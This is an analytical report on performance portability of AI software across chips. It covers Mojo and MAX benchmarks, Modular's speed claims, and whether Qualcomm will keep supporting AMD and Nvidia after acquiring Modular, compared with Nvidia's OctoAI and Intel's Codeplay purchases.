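Suppose, with invented figures, that a program reaches 90 per cent efficiency on one chip and 60 per cent on another. Its score is the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.6), or 72 per cent, a little below the ordinary average of 75. The harmonic mean reflects the total time taken. If the best code needs an hour on each chip, this program needs 67 minutes on the first and 100 on the second. The total is 167 minutes instead of 120, and 120 is 72 per cent of 167. Adding a third chip that the program doesn't support reduces the score to zero.

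The formula gives software a score of zero if it can't run on one of the chips in the test. A software company can avoid this by leaving that chip out, so a score means little without the list of chips. When Pennycook and colleagues applied the formula to a memory benchmark, the original version scored 96 per cent and two newer versions scored about 86 per cent, but the newer versions ran on a wider variety of chips.

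A score also applies to only one problem. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) tested language models running through WebGPU, the programming interface that gives web pages access to a GPU. Several models ran on Arm's and Imagination's GPUs when the conversation was empty, but crashed when its stored record was 2,048 tokens long. The same software on the same chips would therefore score above zero for a short conversation but zero for a longer one.

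The formula excludes programmers' effort by design. As *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023) points out, having separate code for each chip does not lower a program's score. Modular's separate matrix kernels for Nvidia, AMD and Apple would not lower MAX's score, even though they took Modular a good deal of work.

### The reference speed

The reference speed can be the chip's theoretical peak or the best speed anyone has achieved on the same problem. Pennycook and colleagues invented an example in which one program on three platforms scores 13 per cent against the peak and 71 per cent against the best achieved speed. On one platform, it performs 40 billion operations a second, which is 8 per cent of the 500 billion peak but 50 per cent of the best known program's speed.

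Often, no software can reach more than a small share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. When a chip generates text for one user, for example, memory speed limits even the best kernel. For a customer choosing software, it is usually more useful to compare its speed with the best known speed on the same chip, which tends to come from the chipmaker's own library.

Even the chip maker's own library can be a poor baseline. CloudRift's *Surfacing a 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* describes a kernel for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, that an engineer wrote as a learning exercise. On batches of 32-bit matrix multiplications, it was 50 to 60 per cent faster than Nvidia's library, cuBLAS. A portable kernel that only matched cuBLAS there would score 100 per cent against it while reaching at most two-thirds of the attainable speed. The Gemma 4 result on Qualcomm's older card, "on par" with the existing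 software, has the same weakness, because outsiders don't know how good that software was.

Nvidia's software, the reference for comparison, also gets faster over time. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia achieved a 2.7-fold gain on the same hardware through software alone, according to The Decoder. A portable layer that had matched Nvidia's software before this gain, and had not improved since, would have fallen to 37 per cent of Nvidia's speed.

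### Independent tests of Mojo

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, and the University of Tennessee ran the main independent test of Mojo. In *Mojo*, Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues (2025) wrote four scientific programs in Mojo, ran them on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300A, and compared the results with those of versions in CUDA and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. They used the thread settings of the existing versions, did no extra tuning, discarded the first run and repeated each measurement at least 100 times.

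Two of the programs depend mainly on memory speed. The stencil updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid using its own value and those of its six neighbours, and BabelStream performs simple operations on lists of 33.5 million numbers. The other two depend mainly on arithmetic. miniBUDE estimates how strongly two molecules bind, which is useful in drug discovery, and Hartree-Fock is a quantum calculation, applied here to groups of helium atoms.

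The first two columns of figures below are Godoy and colleagues' ratios. The last column applies Pennycook's formula to them, counting any ratio above 100 per cent as 100.

| Program | H100, % of CUDA speed | MI300A, % of HIP speed | Harmonic mean, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stencil, 32-bit numbers | 82 | 100 | 90 |
| Stencil, 64-bit numbers | 87 | 100 | 93 |
| BabelStream, copying a list | 101 | 100 | 100 |
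| BabelStream, dot product | 78 | 100 | 88 |
| miniBUDE, work groups of 8 | 82 | 38 | 52 |
| miniBUDE, work groups of 64 | 59 | 38 | 46 |
| Hartree-Fock, 256 atoms | 252 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Hartree-Fock, 1,024 atoms | 1.7 | no result | – |

Mojo did well on the programs whose speed depends on memory. It matched HIP on all of them and was slightly faster than CUDA on four of BabelStream's five operations. The stencil ran slower in Mojo than in CUDA on the H100, although both versions read and wrote main memory equally often. Mojo's compiled code used more registers per thread (24 against 21 with 64-bit numbers) and made poorer use of the caches. Mojo also fell 22 per cent short of CUDA on the dot product, which multiplies two lists element by element and adds up the results. The CUDA version chooses its thread groups to suit the particular Nvidia chip, while Godoy and colleagues kept their Mojo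 version general. A Mojo programmer could probably recover much of the gap by writing separate code for Nvidia chips, but would then have more code to maintain.

Godoy and colleagues say Mojo was slower on miniBUDE mainly because it lacked the "fast-math" setting that CUDA and HIP have, which lets a compiler trade a little accuracy for speed. This may well explain the H100 result, where Mojo was mostly slower than CUDA with fast-math on but faster than CUDA with it off. It can't fully explain the MI300A result, because HIP was faster than Mojo even with fast-math off.

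Hartree-Fock relies on atomic operations, which let many threads add to the same number in memory without losing each other's updates. With 256 atoms, Mojo took 187 milliseconds on the H100, compared with 472 milliseconds for CUDA, but on the MI300A it took 25 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for HIP. With 1,024 atoms and a more detailed calculation, Mojo was also slower on the H100, by a factor of 55 compared with CUDA. Godoy and colleagues could not fully explain this and suspected an unusual fault in Mojo's AMD support.

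The paper summarises each program's results with an arithmetic mean, but warns that this score can mislead. Hartree-Fock scored 0.92, the same as the stencil, because its large gain on Nvidia's chip offset its collapse on AMD's. The harmonic mean for the 256-atom Hartree-Fock case is 0.014, which is much closer to what a customer with AMD's chips would experience.

The AMD results may also be out of date, because Godoy and colleagues used a development build of Mojo from June 2025, the month it gained support for AMD's MI300 series. Mojo has since reached version 1.0. The memory results are the most relevant to AI, because generating text for one user also depends on memory speed. None of the four programs is a large matrix multiplication or an attention kernel, so they barely test the work involved in reading long prompts or serving many users at once.

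Later work on Mojo does little to fill this gap. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on financial AI, puts the language's speed within 10 to 20 per cent of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA. But its chart of five AI workloads uses published benchmarks, including Modular's own, so it is not an independent check. In *Mojo for Robotics*, outside developers report moving six robot-navigation kernels to Mojo from SYCL, an open standard for running C++ on several makers' chips. They timed both versions on an Nvidia RTX A5000, so their test compares two portable languages on one chip.

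Studies of other portable tools suggest that Mojo's mixed results are normal. *High-Performance Portable GPU Primitives for Arbitrary Types and Operators in Julia* (2026) cites one earlier study that found penalties of 5 to 30 per cent against chip-specific code and another that found slowdowns of two to three times. Problem size can matter as much as the tool. In *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a physics program written with Kokkos, a portable C++ library, reached 81.5 per cent of native CUDA speed on its smallest grid and 99.4 per cent on its largest. The small grid left much of the GPU idle, so the fixed time needed to start each kernel made up a larger share of the running time.

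The kind of kernel matters even more. *What Irregularity Costs* (Korolev, 2026) compares the same program written for an Nvidia GPU in CUDA, Rust and Triton, a Python-based kernel language. The three versions ran at similar speeds on the stage with a regular pattern of work. Triton was more than ten times slower on the stage that searched a table and inserted entries, where each thread had a different amount of work. Korolev traces much of this to a limitation in Triton's atomic operations, the same kind of operation that caused Mojo's trouble in Hartree-Fock. The speed of AI-written kernels also varies between chips. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), kernels from one coding agent stayed mostly correct on six platforms, but their relative speed fell from 0.86 on Nvidia to 0.18 on another platform.

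### Modular's own figures

Modular's most detailed speed figures are for matrix multiplication on the B200, an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. In *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, Taha, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved a Mojo kernel in steps, using matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The first version performed 5.6 trillion operations a second, or 0.3 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library. The last performed 1,772.9 trillion, or 100.6 per cent. On matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the same kernel reached 90 per cent of cuBLAS's speed.

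The first version, which is the closest to code that would run on any GPU, is over 300 times slower than the last. Most of the gain came from using features of Nvidia's hardware, and the final step used a work scheduler new in Blackwell. So the result is good evidence that Mojo gives programmers full access to a chip, but it doesn't show that a kernel that is fast on one chip stays fast on another.

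Taha and colleagues also explain how they fitted the kernel to Google's Gemma 3 27B model. With the usual tile size, one of the model's multiplications splits into 128 pieces. The B200 has 148 processors, so 20 would sit idle. A slightly narrower tile makes 148 pieces, one for each processor. A chip with a different number of processors would need a different tile, so Modular has a tool that tries many settings and keeps the fastest. On the matrix shapes in this model, Modular claims to match the best existing kernels or beat them by up to 6 per cent.

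The cuBLAS result is believable, partly because *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4* lists several independent developers who have beaten or nearly matched Nvidia's library on Blackwell.

Modular's figures for whole models are less detailed. *Day Zero Launch* (2026) reports that MAX served Gemma 4 with 15 per cent higher throughput than vLLM, an open-source model server that also runs on several makers' chips, on a B200. Modular names the vLLM build it used for the accuracy tests (0.18.2rc1.dev73), but not the length of the requests or the number of users in the speed test. In the announcement's title, Modular promises the fastest performance on both Nvidia and AMD, but the only AMD figures are for accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 84.72 per cent on the B200 and 84.94 per cent on AMD's MI355X. These scores are decent evidence that the model is about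 as accurate on either chip, but they don't show how fast it runs on AMD's.

Modular's boldest claim about AMD, made in September 2025, was that MAX on the MI355X could outperform vLLM on Blackwell. It cited early benchmarks from its first two and a half weeks with access to the AMD chip. That comparison changes both the chip and the software, so the result could mean that AMD's chip is faster for the task, that MAX is better than vLLM, or that vLLM was badly tuned for Blackwell, which was still fairly new. Modular also claimed that MAX beat vLLM "by wide margins" on the MI355X itself. This comparison is more useful, but it still leaves out AMD's own software.

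The choice of rivals also weakens later comparisons. Slides that Modular presented in 2026 compare MAX with vLLM for language models and with PyTorch's Diffusers library for image generation. They leave out SGLang, another leading open-source server, and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own server. The release notes in NewReleases' *MAX 26.3 / Mojo 1.0.0b1* claim better performance than FlashInfer, a specialised kernel library, but only for one kind of 4-bit matrix multiplication in one model on the B200.

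These figures aren't enough to calculate a performance portability score for MAX. Suppose Nvidia's own server were 30 per cent faster than vLLM on Gemma 4 (an invented figure). MAX's efficiency on the B200 would then be 1.15 / 1.30, or 88 per cent. The score would still require MAX's efficiency on the MI355X, measured on the same model against the best software for that chip.

### Rankings of Modular Cloud

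Modular Cloud has done well in outside tests of serving speed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석* compares 11 companies that offer Gemma 4 31B over the internet. SambaNova, which makes its own AI chips, was fastest at 488 tokens a second. Modular came second with 290, about twice as fast as third place, and had the shortest wait for an answer. Artificial Analysis ranked Modular first of ten on both measures with the model's reasoning mode off.

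Artificial Analysis labels Modular's version NVFP4, which is Nvidia's 4-bit number format, so the service was probably using Nvidia's GPUs. The format also accounts for some of the speed. Gemma's 31 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, compared with 62 at 16 bits, so the chip has a quarter as much to read for each token. Some competitors may have been serving the model with more bits per weight. An engineer who wants to judge MAX has to separate the software's effect on speed from the effects of the number format and the chip.

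There is similar evidence from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to competing providers. Modular reports that it served OpenRouter's customers for months under the name ModelRun and consistently ranked at or near the top for latency and throughput. OpenRouter's page *Google: Gemma 4 31B* lists each provider's latency, throughput and uptime. These figures are useful to a buyer, but they don't separate the software's effect on speed from the chip's.

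Modular's largest public success is running the M3 model for the Chinese company MiniMax, on a dedicated deployment that handles "billions of tokens per minute". MiniMax's president praised the performance and the cost per token in a statement that Modular published, but gave no figures and named no chip. Efficiency is hard to judge from the volume alone. *Running MiniMax M3 on H100*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, measured 1,141 tokens a second per GPU, counting prompts and answers, when each user received 50 tokens a second. At that rate, one billion tokens a minute would take about 14,600 H100s. Modular may well have newer chips, and its total may include prompt tokens whose results it had already stored, which take very little computation to process again.

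Modular's public M3 service, which is separate from MiniMax's deployment, was among the ten providers in an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' ranking, but not among the three fastest. The newer version, *MiniMax-M3 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, lists nine providers and does not include Modular. The company may have switched to a newer model, since Artificial Analysis' *Modular* lists M3.1-Flash among its models.

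First place in every ranking would not show that Modular's software is portable, because a company could reach the top with software that ran only on Nvidia's B200. Nvidia's customers do this with CUDA all the time. To learn anything about portability from Modular Cloud, an outsider would need to know which chip served each request and how fast the best rival software ran on that chip.

### A fair test across chips

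A fair test would run one release of MAX on, say, a B200 and an MI355X, and compare it on each chip with the best current alternative, including the chipmaker's own serving software. Every run would use the same model, prompt and answer lengths, and share of cached prompts. Nvidia's and AMD's 4-bit formats differ, so the testers would either use a format that both chips support or require the same accuracy from both.

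Testers would also have to hold constant the speed that each user receives. When SemiAnalysis raised it from 50 to 200 tokens a second on the H100, total output per GPU fell from 1,141 to 505. A tester could therefore make one chip look more than twice as productive as an identical one by letting it serve each user more slowly.

Two existing comparisons of Nvidia's and AMD's chips come close to this design, but neither tests MAX. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) used equal servers with eight GPUs and tested both makers' own software and vLLM. It found that AMD's chip produced up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's. TensorWave, a cloud company specialising in AMD's chips, supplied the AMD hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* fixed the speed per user at 50 tokens a second and named the software and number format for each chip. For one large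 DeepSeek model, it put the MI355X's cost 48 per cent above the B200's. The two comparisons used different models and workloads, so both may be right. Testing MAX on a single model would also be too narrow.

The testers should also record how long engineers spent tuning for each chip, because a high score on a second chip is weak evidence of portability if it took a year of tuning. Modular had worked with the MI355X for less than three weeks when it published its first results. Modular publishes its benchmarking script, so anyone who can rent both chips could begin testing.

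## Whether Modular will keep supporting Nvidia, AMD and other rival chips

Regular tests of MAX on several makers' chips would also help show whether Qualcomm treats its rivals fairly. Qualcomm now owns MAX and sells chips that compete with most of the hardware it runs on. Vendor neutrality means treating competing makers' chips alike in support, timing and tuning, whoever owns the software. An owner can commit to neutrality in several ways, some much firmer than others.

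| Form of neutrality | What the owner does | What happens if it changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Announces that it will support rivals' chips | Customers can complain or leave |
| Contractual duty | Signs an agreement to support a chip to a stated standard | The other party can sue |
| Equal treatment in practice | Supports and tunes for every maker's chips equally soon and equally well | Outsiders can measure the difference |
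| Shared control | Hands decisions to a body that no single chipmaker controls | It can't change course alone |

These forms don't always occur together. A company can treat its rivals equally for years without signing a contract to do so. It can also sign a contract that keeps a rival's chip running at a tolerable speed while assigning its best engineers to its own chips.

After its August conference, Modular wrote that it would continue to support and optimise for many kinds of hardware, "including hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm Technologies' platforms". This is more useful than most public statements because it covers optimisation as well as support, so Modular would break it by letting its kernels for rival chips fall behind. But Modular named no chips, set no time period or speed standard, and gave nobody outside the company a right to enforce the commitment. Its planned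 industry alliance might eventually lead to a firmer one.

Qualcomm's own wording is vaguer. When it completed the purchase, it promised leading performance across "CPUs, GPUs, NPUs, and custom silicon", all of which it makes itself. Amon spoke of running AI efficiently on any hardware, but nothing in the announcement mentioned competitors. In June the two companies promised excellent performance on new Qualcomm chips from the first day of sale, but the August pledge includes no such promise for new AMD or Nvidia chips.

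### The commercial case for supporting rivals

The best reason to believe the pledge is that Qualcomm would hurt itself by breaking it. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers adopt a portable layer only if it runs on chips they already have.
2. Most of those chips are Nvidia's.
3. Qualcomm's share of the data-centre market is small.
4. Dropping rivals' chips would therefore drive away most of Modular's users and destroy what Qualcomm paid for.

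CUDA is a counterexample to the first step. Developers adopted it together with Nvidia's chips, and a firm buying hardware for a new service can still choose the chip and the software together. But CUDA didn't have to displace an established rival, and Qualcomm needs a layer that works well on Nvidia's GPUs if it is to carry out its plan to win over firms that still rent them. Modular also acts as if it believes the first step. Its August release, the first after the sale, extended Apple support back to the M1, a chip from 2020, and added the Steam Deck, a handheld games console. Many developers own one of these devices, though data centres don't buy them.

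The second step applies least to the largest companies, because Google and Amazon run much of their AI on their own chips and compilers. So Nvidia's share is probably higher among the firms that might depend on Modular than in the market as a whole.

Qualcomm's forecasts support the third step. Its target for fiscal 2029 is a little over $15 billion from all its data-centre products, about 2 per cent of the $680 billion it expects the accelerator market alone to be worth that year. If Qualcomm is right about both figures, almost all potential users of MAX will still be running other companies' chips at the end of the decade.

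The fourth step is the weakest, because Qualcomm bought a team as well as a platform. More than a fifth of the shares it paid belong to executives who must stay until 2030 to keep them, and its unusual AI250 accelerator needs the kind of software Modular's team knows how to write. If Modular dropped support for AMD, Qualcomm would still have that team, although engineers who joined to write software for every chip might leave. But it would lose the "Android moment" that Amon described to investors, which depends on other manufacturers using the software too.

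So Qualcomm has good reasons to keep supporting rival chips in the next few years, but much less reason to support AMD's and Nvidia's chips quite as well as its own.

### Slower tuning for rivals' chips

Modular's software can support a chip but run too slowly on it to be useful. Its first matrix kernel for Nvidia's B200 gave correct answers at 0.3 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's own library. Even a fast kernel can fall behind if it isn't updated, because Nvidia keeps improving its own software.

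Whether Qualcomm would gain from such neglect depends on how many users left because of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that firms using MAX spend $10 billion a year on accelerators and that Qualcomm wins 5 per cent of this, or $500 million, in fair competition. If favouring its own chips raised its share to 8 per cent, it would earn the same amount from only $6.25 billion of spending. Qualcomm would therefore earn more unless firms responsible for at least 37.5 per cent of the spending gave up MAX. If it instead started with 40 per cent and gained the same three points, it would earn less than before once firms responsible for about 7 per cent of the spending had left.

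On these figures, Qualcomm would lose least from quiet favouritism while its share is small, because it has few sales to lose. This complicates the common worry that Qualcomm will treat rival chips fairly until its share grows and then favour its own. The worry is still partly justified, because the calculation assumes that the firms that leave are typical. If Qualcomm had 40 per cent of the market, the firms leaving would mostly be owners of neglected chips, so it would lose fewer sales than the figures imply.

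Qualcomm has a stronger reason to treat rival chips fairly. Few people use Modular's platform yet compared with CUDA, so a reputation for favouritism would drive away future users as well as present ones. This will deter Qualcomm only if someone compares the chips regularly enough to notice favouritism. Modular published its kernels in 2025 and began accepting outside contributions that June, so AMD could also repair a neglected kernel itself, though it would then be paying to maintain a competitor's product.

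A shortage of engineers could lead Modular to support some chips better than others, even if nobody intended it. Before the sale, Modular's staff explained in a forum thread, *Optimization for TPU (Cloud)*, that they chose one chip architecture at a time and made sure it worked well before moving to the next. With 150 people, the company had little choice, and it now also has to write kernels for Qualcomm's older card and three generations of Dragonfly accelerators.

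Modular could keep its pledge to support AMD's chips and still deliver new models to AMD's customers later than to Qualcomm's. When Google released Gemma 4 in April, MAX ran it on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs the same day, according to Modular's *Modverse #54* (Frasca, 2026). Qualcomm's card followed in the summer. Suppose the next popular model needs two special kernels on each of four kinds of chip, each kernel takes one engineer three weeks, and four engineers are free. They can finish two kinds of chip after three weeks and the other two after six, so somebody has to decide which chips wait. If Qualcomm's chips are in the first group and AMD's in the second, AMD's customers will get the model three weeks after Qualcomm's.

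Qualcomm has promised Modular more investment, which should help once new engineers have learned the code. Modular can also let chipmakers and contractors do more of the work. Reyes and colleagues already use AI agents to optimise kernels and move models to MAX. More engineers and better tools would reduce the backlog, but a manager at a Qualcomm subsidiary would still decide which work comes first.

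### An unreleased AMD chip

Modular's neutrality is hardest to maintain for chips that aren't on sale yet. If AMD wanted MAX to run well on a new accelerator at launch, Modular's engineers would need to start work months earlier, using details that AMD keeps secret from competitors such as Qualcomm, which now owns Modular.

Reyes and colleagues' account of the work on Qualcomm's own card indicates what AMD would have to share. Qualcomm's engineers explained the hardware to Modular's kernel writers in regular technical sessions and learned in return how Modular's software stressed the chip. Reyes and colleagues credit the documentation and direct contact with making a working backend fast. For AMD's new chip, the equivalent information would include its memory sizes, the data layout its matrix units require, its speed in each number format and the faults in early samples. A competitor could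 use this to estimate how the chip would perform on most AI models.

Qualcomm probably couldn't copy AMD's design in time, since a new accelerator takes years to develop. Its sales staff could act much faster, by cutting a price or bringing forward an announcement before AMD's launch. Modular has also built a knowledge base on the Dragonfly chips for its AI tools to consult. A similar one for AMD's chip would help the kernel writers, but also anyone else at Qualcomm who gained access to it. Lattner is now responsible for advanced AI software across Qualcomm, so any rule about AMD's secrets would have to specify what he may see.

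AMD could avoid the problem by giving Modular nothing until the launch. That would not be much of a change. AMD's MI300X went on sale in December 2023, and Modular announced official support for it in June 2025. AMD launched the MI355X that same month, and Modular published its first results for it in September. But if Qualcomm's new chips now get tuned kernels on their first day and AMD's get them three months later, Qualcomm will have a head start on MAX even if everyone at Modular behaves properly.

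An information barrier, or firewall, would let AMD share the details earlier. A separate group of engineers would work on the chip in a restricted code repository, Modular would log who read what, and an outside auditor would check the logs. Those engineers would have to wait before moving to Qualcomm's own projects. This is hard for a small company, because it can't move its scarce kernel specialists freely between chips.

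AMD's other choice is to have its own engineers or a contractor write the backend privately, then publish it on launch day. This has become much easier. Modular published most of MAX's remaining source code in October, and Reyes and colleagues write that the next version of DeviceContext will let chipmakers do this work themselves. Since August, a separate backend has been able to define its own kinds of memory, so AMD wouldn't have to reveal a new one by adding it to Modular's shared list. A build still under development checks an outside package's kernels when it loads them and identifies any faulty line, which makes it easier to work without Modular's help. The method fails if the new chip needs a change to the shared compiler, because AMD would have to either explain the change to Modular or maintain its own modified copy. AMD would also be taking engineers away from ROCm, its own alternative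 to CUDA.

Modular has publicly offered only one of these safeguards, the means for chipmakers to do the work themselves. Neither Qualcomm's announcement of the completed purchase nor Modular's August post mentions an information barrier, an auditor or any rules about rivals' secrets. AMD and Modular may have a private agreement, since chipmakers routinely sign confidentiality agreements with software suppliers and rarely publish them. But a private agreement would not reassure a smaller chipmaker deciding whether to approach Modular. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) concludes that Qualcomm will have to show that Modular is independent enough if it wants contributions from competing chipmakers. Techzine's *Mojo programming language reaches version 1.0* raises the same problem for developers, who have to trust Qualcomm not to steer the language towards its own products.

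### Support for each maker's chips

Modular uses the word "support" both for chips that serve paying customers and for chips on which it has only just got a model running. The table below separates three levels of support. Support is demonstrated if Modular or a partner has run the software on the chip, usable if an outside developer can install a release and run models on the chip, and in production if the software serves customers' traffic on the chip.

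| Chip family | Level of support | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | In production | Modular Cloud serves customers on them |
| AMD GPUs | In production | Also in Modular Cloud; MI300X and MI325X officially supported since June 2025, MI355X results since September 2025 |
| Apple GPUs | Usable | Many models on M3 and newer since June 2026; M1 and M2 since August |
| Intel | Usable on CPUs | MAX runs on ordinary processors, but the August release notes name no interface for Intel's GPUs |
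| AWS Trainium | Demonstrated at most | Modular announced support in August but named no model running on it |
| Google TPU | Demonstrated | Ported by the contractor HTEC |
| Qualcomm | Demonstrated | Gemma 4 on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, GPT-2 on the Dragonfly AI200 |

Modular's support for Nvidia's and AMD's chips is well ahead of its support for Qualcomm's, because Modular spent years working on their GPUs before it joined Qualcomm. It had also become close to AMD. Frasca reports that Modular sponsored AMD's developer conference in April, where Lattner presented results showing image generation on the MI355X running 3.8 times as fast as with PyTorch's own compiler. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026) reports that an AMD executive joined Modular on stage in August.

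Qualcomm's late start also makes favouritism harder to detect. Modular will have to do a lot of work on Dragonfly in 2027 just to support it as well as it supports AMD's chips, so a long list of Qualcomm improvements would prove little. A growing delay before new models run well on AMD's chips would be better evidence of favouritism.

### Releases before and after the purchase

Modular publishes a new version of MAX every five to eight weeks, with notes on what has changed. The versions below date from before and after the deal, which the companies announced on 24 June and Qualcomm declared complete on 29 July.

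| Version | Date in 2026 | Chip work in Modular's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3 | 7 May | Faster 4-bit matrix kernel for Nvidia's B200 |
| 26.4 | 18 June | Most compatible models on Apple's M3 and newer; 8-bit attention for Gemma 4 on the B200 |
| 26.5 | 11 August | Apple GPUs back to the M1; faster attention and image generation on Apple's M5 |
| 26.6 | 17 September | None named; audio generation and more models |
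| 26.7 | 22 October | Source code for the Nvidia, AMD, Apple and CPU backends |

The first two rows come from Modular's *MAX v26.3* and *MAX 26.4 / Mojo 1.0.0b2*, and the last two from summaries on the company's blog. AMD's chips are missing from the first four rows, but two of those versions came out before the companies announced the deal, so the headlines alone are poor evidence that Qualcomm led Modular to give AMD lower priority.

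The kernel section of the full notes for 26.5, by contrast, lists 14 changes under AMD's heading, seven under Apple's, and more than 20 others specific to Nvidia's GPUs, mostly Blackwell. None is labelled as work for Qualcomm's chips. The entries vary a lot in size, so the counts are only a rough guide, but some of the AMD work was substantial. Modular raised total throughput on the MI355X by 37 per cent by merging operations in a 4-bit mixture-of-experts model. It also made one way of exchanging data between four AMD GPUs about 2.7 times as fast as its previous default. On Apple's M5, it brought matrix multiplication to within 2 or 3 per cent of the speed of Apple's own library.

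However, Modular did most of this work before Qualcomm owned it. Modular's *MAX releases* lists a test build of 26.5 dated 29 July, the day Qualcomm announced that the purchase was complete. Qualcomm owned Modular for only the last two weeks of the 54 days between versions 26.4 and 26.5. The notes are good evidence that Modular kept supporting rival chips while the sale was pending, but weaker evidence about what it has done since.

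Versions 26.6 and 26.7 are the first that Modular produced entirely under Qualcomm's ownership. They took 37 and 35 days, less than any of the previous four, so the purchase hasn't slowed releases. Modular's summaries are too general to show which makers' chips have become faster. But Modular published the source code for some competitors' chips before the code for Qualcomm's own. In its October blog announcement, it invited developers to study the Nvidia, AMD and Apple backends, and promised the code for Qualcomm's Dragonfly and Google's TPU "in the coming months". An AMD engineer can now find and fix a fault in the AMD backend without asking Modular for access to the code.

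The August notes also include some changes that favour Nvidia. Modular wrote a faster component for storing conversation records in the host's memory and on disk. It works only with CUDA, but Modular now recommends it over two older components, which remain available. A new memory manager is on by default for Nvidia's GPUs, while users of AMD's MI300 series have to turn it on themselves. Modular also switched off a newer attention kernel on AMD's GPUs because a timing fault made it produce invalid numbers.

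These differences probably arose because Nvidia's GPUs have more users and Modular has worked on them for longer. Modular did not support all chips equally even as an independent company, so a critic who finds that support for AMD's chips lags in 2027 will need to show that the gap has widened since the sale.

### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

HTEC, an engineering services company, made the TPU port. Modular says a few HTEC engineers did the work in a few months, with Modular's staff only supporting them. The port is the best evidence so far that Modular's engineers needn't be a bottleneck. A contractor like HTEC could also work on an unreleased AMD chip under an agreement with AMD, without passing anything to Qualcomm before the launch.

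HTEC had two advantages that another contractor might lack. Several people at Modular wrote in the forum thread that they had worked on or with the TPU's software, so they could answer difficult questions. The TPU had also been on the market for years, so HTEC didn't depend on an early sample. HTEC presumably also had private access to at least some of the code for Modular's existing backends, which Modular published only in October. Modular has given no speeds for the TPU, so the port may still need much of the tuning that took weeks on Qualcomm's card, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

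In August Modular promised to bring new accelerators, including the TPU and Trainium, into production within months. Plushcap's index of the company's posts runs to 4 November, 11 weeks after the conference, and lists no announcement that either had reached production. Modular could have started using them without announcing it, but it had just promised the service and had good reason to publicise it. Progress on Trainium has been less visible than on the TPU. In October Modular named the TPU, but not Trainium, among the backends whose code it would publish next.

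Qualcomm has a new reason to want the Trainium work to continue. In September it announced a collaboration on data-centre products with Amazon, which makes Trainium, and it would not want to offend a partner. Amazon can also help with the port in ways HTEC could not, because it knows the chip's undocumented details and can supply as many chips as Modular needs for testing.

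## What happened when chip companies bought software their rivals used

By early December 2026 Qualcomm had owned Modular for just over four months, too short a time to test its promise to support rivals' chips. Other chip companies have bought software that ran on competitors' hardware, some of them several years ago.

### Nvidia and OctoAI

Like Modular, the Seattle start-up OctoAI sold software that ran AI models efficiently on several makers' chips. Customers could rent the software as a cloud service. The company grew out of TVM, an open-source compiler that translates AI models for many kinds of chip. Its chief executive, Luis Ceze, was a University of Washington professor and one of TVM's creators. OctoAI had worked with AMD and Amazon's cloud division as well as Nvidia, according to Business Insider.

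Nvidia bought OctoAI in September 2024. By the end of that month, OctoAI was telling customers that it would cut off their access to all its services on 31 October (BigDATAwire, 2024), which gave them about a month to find another supplier.

Nvidia seems to have made no promises about OctoAI. It declined to comment on the purchase, according to GeekWire's *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI, a Seattle startup*. All customers lost the service, including those running on Nvidia's GPUs, who could still use Nvidia's own software. But customers who had chosen OctoAI to keep their choice of chips open lost the product that let them do so. *OctoAI* (2026), an entry in a software directory, puts the team and its technology in Nvidia's inference business, including NIM, a set of packaged models and serving software.

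TVM survived Nvidia's purchase of OctoAI, and new versions have appeared since. Nvidia could hire TVM's creators but could not buy the project, because it belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. TVM's survival was little help to a firm that had been renting OctoAI's service, because a compiler doesn't come with servers, tuned models or customer support.

Modular Cloud's customers are exposed in the same way. MiniMax would have trouble finding thousands of accelerators elsewhere within a month, even with all of MAX's source code. But Qualcomm has less reason to close the service than Nvidia had, because Nvidia already had inference software that its customers used, while Qualcomm is counting on Modular to supply some.

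### Intel and Codeplay

Intel's position was more like Qualcomm's. In 2022 it was preparing to sell GPUs for data centres and needed programmers to move their code off CUDA. Codeplay, an Edinburgh company, wrote compilers for SYCL, the open standard for portable C++. American government laboratories had already hired it to make SYCL work on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Intel bought Codeplay for £48 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *Foresight Group sells Codeplay Software for £48 million to Intel*.

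Writing for Intel in *Intel to Acquire Codeplay Software*, Curley promised that Codeplay would extend SYCL into "cross-architecture and multi-vendor products", remain a separate subsidiary and keep its open approach.

For about two years Intel did what it had promised. In December 2022 it released plugins, written by Codeplay, that let programs built with Intel's tools run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The following July, Codeplay's *The Future of ComputeCpp* (2023) gave users eight weeks' notice that Codeplay would stop supporting ComputeCpp, the compiler it had developed for more than ten years. Codeplay moved the main features into DPC++, an open-source compiler that already worked with GPUs from all three companies. Customers had to change compilers, but users of rival chips kept their support, and more of the code became open.

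Codeplay's *All Updates*, a dated index of the company's posts, lists improvements to both plugins in July 2024. That November, Codeplay moved another tool, a kit for bringing SYCL to new accelerators, to the Unified Acceleration Foundation. Codeplay had announced the launch of this industry body in 2023.

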